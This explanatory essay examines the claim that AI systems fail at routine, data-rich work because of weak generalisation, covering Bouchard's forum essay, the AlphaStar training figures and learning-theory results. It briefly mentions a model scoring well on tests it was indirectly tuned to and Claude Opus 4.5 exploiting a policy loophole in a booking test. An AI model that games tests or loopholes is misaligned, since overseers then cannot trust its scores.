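# Why AI systems fail at practical tasks that have plenty of text data and seldom change

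## The claim and how it can be tested

In deep learning, a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly all the AI systems that people now use to draft letters, write programs or sort invoices are built this way. Such a system can write fluently about a subject and still fail at routine work in it, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is weak generalisation. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, and according to this explanation, the systems do so only when the new cases are very similar to their training examples.

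Yarrow Bouchard gives an unusually strong version of that explanation in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 November 2025. The essay argues against the forecast that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual competence, will arrive within a few years through scaling, meaning more data and more computing power. Four of its five arguments concern the electricity that further scaling would need, the difficulty of learning from video, the many skills for which nobody has collected data, and the need to adapt when conditions change. The fifth assumes that the data exists and conditions stay the same. Even then, Bouchard writes, current systems "already fail at real world tasks" because they generalise poorly. Bouchard adds that this weakness seems to be "a fundamental feature"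 of deep learning and deep reinforcement learning in their present form, though new fundamental ideas within those methods could one day change it.

The argument also does not depend on the fact that a model stops learning once it is released. In the comments under *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard explains that the essay assumes, for argument's sake, that systems could keep learning from new experience, and argues that they would still generalise too poorly for most jobs.

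Bouchard's evidence for this claim is about invention rather than ordinary work. Bouchard argues in the body of the essay that no language model had yet produced a correct and novel idea in any field. That is no longer true. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, OpenAI credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. But failing to invent is different from failing to reconcile a bank statement, so the claim about ordinary work needs its own test.

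### Four assertions in one

The claim packs together four assertions:

1. AI systems fail at real tasks that have plenty of text data and are stable, meaning that the rules and the standard of success stay much the same over the period considered.
2. Weak generalisation causes these failures.
3. The weakness is fundamental to deep learning and deep reinforcement learning as now known.
4. New ideas within deep learning could still remove it.

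Each can be true while the next is false. Suppose an AI system books a supplier's invoice to the wrong account. The failure is real, but perhaps nobody gave the system last year's ledger or told it that the owner buys stationery on a personal card. In that case, a competent person new to the business would have made the same mistake, so the error isn't evidence that the system generalises poorly.

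Suppose the system had everything it needed but failed because the invoice was laid out unlike any in its training data. Weak generalisation caused that failure, but it may be a defect of one model, absent from a successor trained on more varied invoices. To show that the weakness is fundamental, researchers would have to find it persisting across models and amounts of training. A fundamental weakness could also be impossible to fix with the field's current approach. If the problem comes from fitting a network to examples at all, a better fitting method will not help, and the remedy has to be a different kind of system. Bouchard does not make this stronger claim.

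Bouchard does not say what would count as "new fundamental ideas". If every improvement counts, no result could show that the weakness was not fundamental to the older methods. A fair test needs a definition chosen beforehand. One sensible definition would include changes in how the network learns from its data, but exclude more data, more computing power and more practice tasks.

### How a current system is made

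Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the procedure step by step. The developer fills the network with random numbers, its weights, and feeds it a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula then scores how much probability it gave to the token that did come next, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights so that the true sequence becomes likelier. The score is the average surprisal,

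$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it and $T$ for the length of the sequence. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token at one eighth costs three. The formula rewards likely text. Whether a sum in the text is correct matters only so far as correct sums are likelier than wrong ones.

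Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the rest of AI development merely harnesses the intelligence that comes out of this stage. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward is often verifiable, meaning that a program can check it, for instance by running a test or comparing a final answer. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things.

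The later stage of training adds substantially to what a system can do. By OpenAI's own record, prediction error changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An argument about the limits of next-token prediction therefore does not settle what a finished system can do.

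To do a job, the finished model runs as an agent. It works in steps, using tools and reading the results, until it judges the task done. The software around it, called the harness, gives it files, tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. A bad result may therefore come from either. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during the job, so the agent keeps what it learns about a particular firm in its working text or notes. It starts the next job without that knowledge unless the harness supplies it again.

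### Error in training and error in use

A little notation makes the question of cause more exact. Let $P$ be the distribution of cases in training, that is, how often each kind of case turns up there, and let $Q$ be the distribution of cases that the system meets in use. For a system $f$, a case $x$ with correct result $y$, and a loss $L$ that puts a number on how bad a mistake is, the expected errors are

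$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(f(x),y)].$$

The gap between them is $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$. Distribution shift is the usual name for a difference between $P$ and $Q$. Training uses only a finite sample from $P$, and the average error on that sample, $\hat{R}$, can be lower than $R_P$ if the network has memorised its examples. The error in use then splits into three pieces:

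$$R_Q = \hat{R} + (R_P - \hat{R}) + (R_Q - R_P).$$

Both brackets measure failures to generalise, $R_P - \hat{R}$ to fresh cases of the familiar kinds and $R_Q - R_P$ to a different mix of cases. The remaining term, $\hat{R}$, measures failure on the training cases themselves. If one agent got 30% of its training cases wrong and another got 2% wrong, but both got 32% wrong in use, their customers would see the same error rate. The first agent never learned the job, while the second learned it but could not apply it to the cases it met in use. Only the second fits Bouchard's explanation.

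A task is stable if $Q$ and the right answer to each case stay the same from year to year. Stability rules out only distribution shift over time, so $Q$ may still differ from $P$.

In practice, $P$ is hard to determine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Outsiders cannot compute $R_P$ from this description, and they often cannot tell whether the training data included a test question, which researchers call contamination.

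Developers can do better by setting text aside and measuring a model's error on it. OpenAI did this with a fixed sample of its own code, scoring 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity, which is average surprisal up to the choice of logarithm, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Prediction on unseen text is therefore improving, and probably fast. But the test only measures how well models predict code, which can improve without models finishing a programmer's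 job more often.

### Text about a job and records of the job

Bookkeeping is an example of an occupation with plenty of text data. Textbooks, examination papers, tax guidance and forum threads explain double entry many times over, and the principles are old. A model trained on these texts can output the rule for depreciating a van.

The work itself deals with the particulars of one firm's ledger, such as a supplier who trades under two names, a customer who always pays three invoices in one transfer and rounds the total down, and an account called "Sundry 2" whose purpose only the previous bookkeeper knew. Hardly any of that is public. Accounting records normally require a password or sign-in, and Anthropic, for example, says its web crawler skips such pages. Private datasets may include some ledgers, but from other firms. Even a complete ledger mostly shows finished entries, with little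 trace of the false starts, the phone call to the supplier or the reason for a correction. An agent would need those details to learn how someone does the job.

So a subject can have abundant text while $P$ contains very few cases of the kind that make up $Q$. AI companies behave as if they know this. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where AI models learn to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel takes the effort as a sign of weakness in the models, since people do not rehearse every piece of software they may ever need. The effort also complicates Bouchard's claim. If firms have to manufacture examples of the work, the data for it was perhaps never plentiful, and the essay's separate argument about missing data would partly explain the failure.

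### Three measures of failure

Whether a system "fails" depends a good deal on the measure. Tests of AI on real work often use three. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that a competent judge would use without edits. The rubric score is the share of listed requirements that an output meets. Reliability is the chance that a system succeeds in every repeated run or on every part of a long task.

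A hypothetical example shows how much an agent's rubric score, acceptance rate and reliability can differ. The agent closes the monthly books of ten small firms, and an accountant checks each set against twenty requirements. Four sets meet all twenty. The other six each miss two, for example because an invoice was entered twice and a loan repayment was booked as an expense. The agent has met 188 of 200 requirements, so its rubric score is 94%. The accountant would sign only four sets as they stand, so the acceptance rate is 40%. The agent then redoes all ten jobs twice from scratch. Only two firms' books meet all twenty requirements on all three runs, so the reliability over three runs is 20%. In the notation above, $R_Q$ is 0.06 if the loss counts missed requirements and 0.60 if it counts unusable books.

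Reliability is the measure that people most often guess. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a fixed 75% chance of success on a single task passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). This calculation doesn't work for a varied set of tasks. Cubing the bookkeeping agent's 40% success rate would predict that it passes all three runs 6.4% of the time, but it does so 20% of the time because it consistently succeeds with some firms and consistently fails with others. Reliability also falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 95% chance of closing any one month correctly has only a 54% chance of closing twelve months without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent.

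A faulty test can also make a capable system appear to fail. Anthropic says that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task itself is usually broken. The company's Claude Opus 4.5 was once marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The acceptance rate seems the most natural measure for Bouchard's claim because it comes closest to what an employer means by finished work, but its reliability depends on the quality of the judge and the instructions.

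### Three positions on the cause

Some people think the weakness is built into deep learning, so that systems work within what their training covers and fail outside it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard said something similar on a podcast in March 2026. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* quotes him as saying that a model's pretence of intelligence is good enough for many tasks "until you get to the point where it can’t pretend anymore".

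Others hold that the weakness recedes with more training, and falling error on unseen text is the kind of evidence they point to.

A third group thinks that removing it will take new ideas within deep learning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) offers one that Gwern calls speculative: train oversized networks with unusually large adjustments and strong pressure against memorising, in the hope that they jump to rules that generalise. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers a wider range of approaches, including neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with explicit symbols and rules and so lies partly outside deep learning.

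Bouchard's wording partly fits both the first and the last of these views. The sharpest disagreement is with those who expect training to be enough, and it is partly about what counts as success. If a company builds ten thousand practice ledgers and its agent then keeps books well, the failures have gone. Bouchard would still object, in the words of a footnote to the essay: "That’s not generalization, that’s just training." The practice ledgers have moved $P$ towards $Q$, but the agent may be no better than before at a case that neither contains. An employer with ordinary books to keep need not care whether the agent generalizes, but this matters a great deal for the claim that the weakness is fundamental. It can be tested by trying the improved agent on kinds of work that nobody built practice for.

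## The case that weak generalisation is built into deep learning

The suspicion that neural networks can't generalise far beyond their training examples is older than language models. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested it by training a tiny network to return whatever binary number it was given, an experiment he describes in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He trained the network only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and then gave it odd ones. When the input was 1111, it typically returned 1110. Most people who see a few of the even examples decide that the task is copying, and they copy odd numbers too.

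The network made this mistake because a separate set of weights feeds each output digit, and training adjusts each set according to the errors on that digit alone. The last digit's weights had never been trained to produce a 1, and what the other weights had learned about copying a 1 could not transfer to them. The network had learned its training cases perfectly, so the whole failure lay in $R_Q - R_P$.

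Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations that work for any value of a variable, such as "return x". He has since favoured systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, and in a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he made the same criticism of the large networks of the day. Reasoning models did not change his mind. In July 2025, he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 owed part of their progress to writing and running code, which is a symbolic tool.

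### From copying digits to doing a job

François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, gives an account that fits language models more closely. In a 2023 essay, *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, he compares a model to a store of millions of small programs for transforming text, all learned in training to predict text. A request to rewrite a letter in the style of Dickens retrieves one of these programs (rewriting in a style) and supplies its inputs (the letter and Dickens). The programs are points in a continuous space, so the model can also use the points between them, which gives it far more programs than anyone ever wrote down. If Chollet is right, a model should easily handle a new letter or a new author but fail at a job that needs a program unlike any in the store.

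Chollet had already built a test of this in 2019. His ARC benchmark consists of small puzzles on coloured grids, and the solver has to infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answered without reasoning at length first, solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on part of the public practice set, though not on the test puzzles. It still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks, and guessed that it searched through many lines of reasoning to assemble a new program for each puzzle. He changed his view of what a finished system can do, but kept his view of models that only fetch programs.

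That matters for the Effective Altruism Forum essay because Bouchard, in the comments, dismisses nearly all benchmarks as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, with the possible exception of ARC. In the essay, Bouchard grants that ChatGPT and similar systems are impressive, but attributes this to an enormous amount of data covering a great many situations. The range in which they work, Bouchard writes, "extends just barely beyond that". Bouchard has since become more confident, and in an edit of 28 November 2025 put the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000.

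Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that current models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He had in mind models that fix one bug in a program, introduce a second, and bring back the first when the user complains about the second. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) gives the interview's release date as 25 November, less than three weeks after Bouchard's essay.

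Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem and then generate extra ones. He adds that the teams who design practice tasks for reinforcement learning probably take their ideas from the published tests. If models also generalise poorly, they would score well on those tests but do disappointing work.

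Sutskever considered whether evolution might explain the human advantage. He thinks it could for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. But our ancestors didn't write software, and people still learn mathematics and coding quickly and robustly. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period", meaning that the difference would be in how they learn rather than in what they are born knowing. This is suggestive but not decisive, because evolution may have supplied general abilities, such as keeping track of a goal, that also help with programming.

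*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard's follow-up to the essay, reports that in 2023 Sutskever named unreliability as the most likely cause if language models were to disappoint economically, though he did not expect them to. By 2025 he was talking about generalisation instead. He remains optimistic about deep learning. When Patel raised a technical difficulty with training a network to judge its own progress halfway through a task, Sutskever replied that there is "nothing deep learning can't do". He believes that a better learning principle exists and says he has opinions about what it is, but declines to describe them. The one obstacle he allows for is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

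These four people agree that weak generalisation is a problem, but they don't agree on a remedy. Marcus wants explicit symbols, Chollet wants a search for new programs in addition to the stored ones, and Sutskever wants a better way of training networks. Bouchard names no remedy. Only Marcus's remedy, and perhaps Chollet's, would lie partly outside deep learning.

### Replies under the essay

The most substantial reply to Bouchard came from David Mathers, a forecaster with a doctorate in philosophy. Like Bouchard, he thinks general intelligence is unlikely within a few years. But when Bouchard called language models another narrow kind of AI, like AlphaGo, Mathers distinguished AI systems from the methods used to build them. AlphaGo plays only Go, but much the same techniques have produced systems that recognise images, write prose and code, and predict facts about proteins. So the narrowness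 of each system is weak evidence that the method is narrow. Bouchard didn't address this distinction in the next comment, and insisted again that scaling can't fix poor generalisation.

Mathers also reports that Claude raised a clever objection to an idea he had once planned to write a philosophy paper about, and he is fairly sure nobody had published that objection. Anecdotes like this are hard to weigh because no one can check whether the same point had come up in unpublished discussions. His other argument is stronger. He cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that much recent progress came from better algorithms, so limits on electricity and data would not by themselves end progress.

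Another commenter, Matrice, argued that nearly all of Bouchard's points come down to the fact that models stop learning after release. Bouchard rejects this, and seems to be right. Even if a bookkeeping agent could update its weights after every invoice, it would be little help to a small firm if it needed a thousand examples to learn one supplier's habits, because the firm might never receive that many invoices from the supplier.

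In the comments, Bouchard makes the testable prediction that if researchers gave models a wide variety of realistic tasks, graded the results by hand and required the success rate that people achieve, the trend would be "approximately a flat line at zero".

### AlphaStar's practice and a player's

Bouchard's numerical evidence comes from AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play StarCraft II. In this game players gather resources, raise an army and fight in real time while they can see only part of the map. Bouchard writes that AlphaStar played 60,000 years of games against itself to reach Grandmaster, the top league. For comparison the essay imagines a player who turns professional at 35 after spending 16 hours of every day since birth on the game:

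$$35 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 23\ \text{years}, \qquad \frac{60{,}000}{23} \approx 2{,}600.$$

This is the basis for Bouchard's claim that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The figure of 23 years is deliberately absurd, to show that the conclusion holds even when the assumptions favour the machine far too much.

The 60,000 is the doubtful part. Neither of Bouchard's posts gives a source for it, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 2019 paper on the version that reached Grandmaster, give no total in years at all. They do give enough to estimate one. DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents at once for 44 days. Three of these, one for each of the game's three races, were the players that DeepMind wanted. The other nine existed to find weaknesses in them or in the league as a whole. For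 each agent, a central learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, and the agents waited on average 370 milliseconds between observations. Forty-four days is about 3.8 million seconds, so one agent's training covered roughly

$$50{,}000 \times (3.8\times 10^{6}) \times 0.37\ \text{s} \approx 7.0\times 10^{10}\ \text{s} \approx 2{,}200\ \text{years}$$

of play. The learner used each piece of experience twice, which may bring the distinct experience down to 1,100 years. As a check, each agent had 16,000 matches running at any time, and 16,000 matches at normal speed for 44 days come to about 1,900 years. Twelve agents give between 13,000 and 27,000 years. So 60,000 is far too high for one agent, and two to five times too high even for the league.

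An earlier version of AlphaStar needed less play, but its task was easier, with one race, one map and no need to move a camera. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play before the matches in which AlphaStar beat two professionals. Even for this version, it isn't obvious which agents' experience to count. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that the two professionals faced 11 different agents, nearly all picked from the same tournament among hundreds of versions.

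The table compares these totals with Bouchard's 23 years and with the playing time of a more realistic professional, assumed to be 10,000 hours, or 1.14 years of nonstop play.

| Experience counted | Years of play | Multiple of 23 years | Multiple of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | 2,600 | 53,000 |
| Whole league, Grandmaster version (estimate) | 13,000–27,000 | 580–1,200 | 12,000–23,000 |
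| One agent, Grandmaster version (estimate) | 1,100–2,200 | 50–100 | 1,000–2,000 |
| One agent, January version | up to 200 | up to 9 | up to 175 |

Either of the middle rows is defensible. The main agents improved by playing the others, so the league's practice contributed to their skill. But a human professional also learns from opponents who have practised for years, and we don't add their hours to his. Comparing one agent with one person reduces Bouchard's multiple to between 50 and 100, and using the realistic hours then raises it to a thousand or more. The essay's number is therefore wrong, but its conclusion about AlphaStar still holds.

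The comparison leaves out what each side knew at the start. AlphaStar's network began with none of the knowledge that a teenager brings to his first game of StarCraft II. He can already read, use a mouse and recognise a cliff. He knows that an army needs supplies and that an enemy may be hiding something, and he has probably played other games.

AlphaStar also had help. Before any self-play, it learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of players. That is about 20 years of play, at the average of 11 minutes a game that *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports for StarCraft II recordings. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, with less play than the 23 years Bouchard allows the human. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* nevertheless puts the recordings at 1,000 to 10,000 times what people need for comparable skill. By that estimate, a person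 would reach the top sixth of players after 16 to 160 hours, which seems low, at least at the bottom end.

During self-play, DeepMind also penalised the agents for departing from human habits and rewarded them for following openings that people had used. In its second announcement titled *AlphaStar*, from October 2019, DeepMind judged that the system would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies without such prior knowledge. In a simplified experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's easiest built-in opponent.

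The amount of practice AlphaStar needed wasn't a fixed requirement either. *SCC* describes a later deep-learning agent that beat Grandmaster players with an order of magnitude less computation. Computation is not the same as experience, but it mostly determines whether anyone can afford the experience.

The bigger difficulty is that sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs, is different from generalisation. Bouchard's follow-up lists them as separate unsolved problems. How quickly a system learns doesn't determine how well it handles new cases. The evidence from AlphaStar on generalisation is thin, and some of it is favourable. The main agents got steadily better against 17 test strategies that were not used in their training. Bouchard mentions a conjecture among top players that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few Grandmasters met it repeatedly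 and learned how to beat it. The published trial can't confirm this, because DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity from its opponents, gave the final version only 30 games with each race, and stopped the trial of the halfway version while its rating was still rising. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do in repeated play against the same people.

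### No free lunch

AlphaStar is one system from 2019. A mathematical proof would be better evidence that the weakness is built in, since it would also cover models nobody has trained yet. People who argue about the limits of machine learning often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996 in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Suppose each case in a finite set has a right answer of 0 or 1, and a learner sees the answers to some of them. If we average its error on the remaining cases over every possible way of assigning answers, we get one half, whatever the learner does.

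One can check this by hand with a small example. Suppose that three yes-or-no questions describe an invoice, so there are eight kinds of invoice, and each kind belongs under either "equipment" or "expenses". The learner has seen five kinds and must guess the other three, which can be labelled in $2^3 = 8$ ways. Averaged over those eight possibilities, any set of guesses, including a chartered accountant's, gets 1.5 out of 3 right.

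The theorem therefore limits every learner equally, including people. It also assumes that all eight worlds are equally likely, whereas in real bookkeeping similar invoices usually belong in the same account. The theorem still shows that a learner must prefer some patterns to others before it sees the data if it is to do better than chance on unseen cases. Marcus's even numbers fit "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" equally well. People prefer the first rule and his network learned the second, and no amount of further training on even numbers could have shown which was right.

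So it matters whether the patterns that deep learning favours are common in the world. In a 2023 paper on the no-free-lunch theorem, Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson found that real data sets are far more regular than random ones and that neural networks favour regular patterns even before training. Only experiments can settle whether the networks favour the regularities of office work.

### When the cases in use are different

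A more informative result concerns distribution shift. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, published in 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues bound the error of a yes-or-no classifier $f$ that meets cases from $Q$ after training on cases from $P$. Let $H$ be the set of all classifiers that the learner could produce. Then

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the joint error, the smallest value of $R_P(h)+R_Q(h)$ that any single classifier $h$ in $H$ achieves. It is large when no classifier in $H$ does well on both $P$ and $Q$. The distance $d(P,Q)$ also depends on $H$. Two classifiers in $H$ may disagree at different rates on cases from $P$ and cases from $Q$, and $d(P,Q)$ is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair in $H$.

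The proof takes a few lines. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that is best at both jobs. If $f$ errs on a case, then either $h^*$ errs on it too or the two disagree, so

$$R_Q(f) \le R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[f \ne h^*].$$

$f$ and $h^*$ disagree on $Q$ at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than on $P$, by the definition of the distance. On $P$ they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(f)+R_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding up gives the bound.

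Suppose a system misfiles 2% of familiar invoices, half the distance is 0.15, and the joint error is 0.03. The bound then guarantees an error of at most 20% on the new invoices. The actual error could still be 2%, the same as on the familiar invoices, so this upper bound doesn't show that systems must fail. An argument for that would need a lower bound on the error.

For a large network, the bound is usually too high to be useful. If the network can perfectly tell old invoice layouts from new ones, $H$ will normally contain two classifiers that agree on every old layout and disagree on every new one. Half the distance is then 1, so the bound allows any error rate up to 100%.

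Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál come closer to showing that some error is unavoidable in another 2010 paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They show that no method can guarantee success if the two distributions are too far apart, or if no single classifier suits both, even when other conditions are favourable. But the proof covers any learner that sees no answers for the new kind of case, including a human trainee who never gets feedback on the new work.

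Image classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar cases can differ greatly on unfamiliar ones. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* asks whether a network that has learned from 1,000 photographs of bananas could recognise a cartoon banana. Radford, Kim and colleagues in effect tested this in 2021 with their model CLIP. CLIP and an older kind of network both classified 76.2% of standard photographs correctly. On cartoons, paintings and other renditions, the older network fell to 37.7%, while CLIP scored 88.9%. Both were deep networks, so such a fall is not a general property of deep learning. But CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, surely including many cartoons, so Bouchard could attribute its score to training rather than generalisation.

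### Rare cases and memory

Accounts like Chollet's set memory against intelligence. Vitaly Feldman's paper of 2020, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes the contrast look less clean. Feldman considers data with a long tail, in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. Most firms' suppliers are probably like this. He proves that a learner's expected error is at least

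$$\text{opt} + \tau_1 \times E_1 ,$$

where opt is the lowest error that any learner could achieve, $E_1$ is the expected number of training cases that the learner gets wrong among those whose kind appeared just once, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency in future of a kind that has appeared once.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 past invoices, 2,000 of which come from suppliers who appear only once, and that each of these suppliers will send, on average, one in every 20,000 future invoices. If a learner treats the 2,000 invoices as noise and gets those suppliers' future invoices wrong, its error rate rises by $2{,}000/20{,}000$, or 10 percentage points. To avoid this, it has to memorise the 2,000 invoices one by one, including the ones that look like mistakes.

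Feldman's main assumption is that the right answer for a rare kind of case can't be worked out from the other kinds. Where that holds, memorising is part of performing well on new cases, for people as well as networks. A good bookkeeper, for example, remembers that the florist's invoice last March was for repairs to the van. Large networks memorise easily, and in a follow-up study Feldman and Zhang found that memorising accounted for a good part of image classifiers' accuracy on new images. The theorem explains why a system may need to have seen something very like a rare case before it can handle it, but it isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to deep learning.

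### Facts that appear once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala prove a lower limit on how often calibrated models hallucinate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it knew it. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang extend the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and illustrate it with birthdays. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model that didn't see it in training has to guess.

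The argument uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern people who appear in it only once, then about 20% of the next mentions will concern people who haven't appeared at all. For these people, the model can only guess among 365 dates. So a model that has just finished pretraining, and answers birthday questions in the proportions found in its data, will give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time. The exact bound subtracts $2/364$ (roughly half a percentage point), a sampling term that shrinks as the data grows, and a term for poor calibration. A calibrated model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, and pretraining pushes models towards calibration because the surprisal score penalises misplaced confidence.

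The proof applies to any method that learns a calibrated distribution over statements from the same text, not just to neural networks, so the errors come from the training objective. A program that looks up the birthdays it has stored and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. People mostly say they don't know when asked about strangers' birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers could train models to do the same if the usual tests stopped giving more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance.

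For ordinary jobs, the result is a reason to expect errors about local facts. A training set will hardly ever include what an account called "Sundry 2" is for, and a model that has to answer from memory will make something up. But a newcomer would lack this information too, and an agent that can open last year's ledger doesn't have to guess.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Another argument is geometrical. Chollet holds that deep networks interpolate, meaning they fill in between their training examples, and do badly when they have to extrapolate beyond them. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun disputed this use of the terms in their 2021 paper *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They use the strict definition, by which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training cases, the smallest region that contains all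 of them and has no dents or holes.

In high dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training points. If points are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new one will probably fall inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. For $d = 100$ that is about 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues checked standard image collections and found that the test images nearly always lay outside the hull of the training images. Networks still classify these images well, so if extrapolation means predicting outside the hull, they routinely extrapolate successfully.

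In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet uses "interpolation" differently, to mean moving along a curved surface that the network has learned, where neighbouring points are meaningful variations of one another. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits gives a smudge, but a point halfway between them on the surface is another plausible digit. That is a reasonable picture of what networks do, and the hull theorem does not contradict it.

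It is much harder to test, though, because nobody can inspect the surface independently of the network's behaviour. After seeing the results, people can easily decide that every success was on the surface and every failure off it. To make a prediction, Chollet and those who agree with him have to say beforehand which tasks are off the surface, as he did with ARC.

Some theorems do apply specifically to neural networks. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied simple feedforward networks built from the common "ReLU" unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They proved, under idealised assumptions about training, that such a network's output soon becomes a straight line as one moves away from the training data in any direction. A network that has learned $x^2$ for values between −1 and 1 will continue with a straight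 line and be badly wrong at 10, and more examples between −1 and 1 won't help. This is much the sort of weakness that Bouchard describes, but it is specific to the network's design. The same paper shows that graph networks, whose structure mirrors the steps of a calculation, can extrapolate correctly on tasks such as finding shortest paths if the designer builds in the right operations.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a proven limit of their own. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer that must answer immediately can only perform computations that split into a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input is. This rules out problems that computer scientists believe need many steps in sequence. In 2024 they showed that the limit no longer holds when the transformer can write out intermediate steps, as reasoning models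 do. Neither theorem implies that an agent built on a large transformer that reasons in writing would be unable to keep a firm's books.

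## The case that the failures recede with more training

Neither the theorems nor the record of older networks shows that present-day agents must fail at office work. Many people who build these agents think no principle is missing. They attribute failures at invoicing or scheduling to training that was too short or too narrow, and expect more training to fix them.

In an interview with Patel in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared reinforcement learning to the early training of language models. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised poorly. By his account, that changed in 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern. Models practised first on competition mathematics and then on code, and he thinks that with enough variety they will cope with tasks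 they have not practised.

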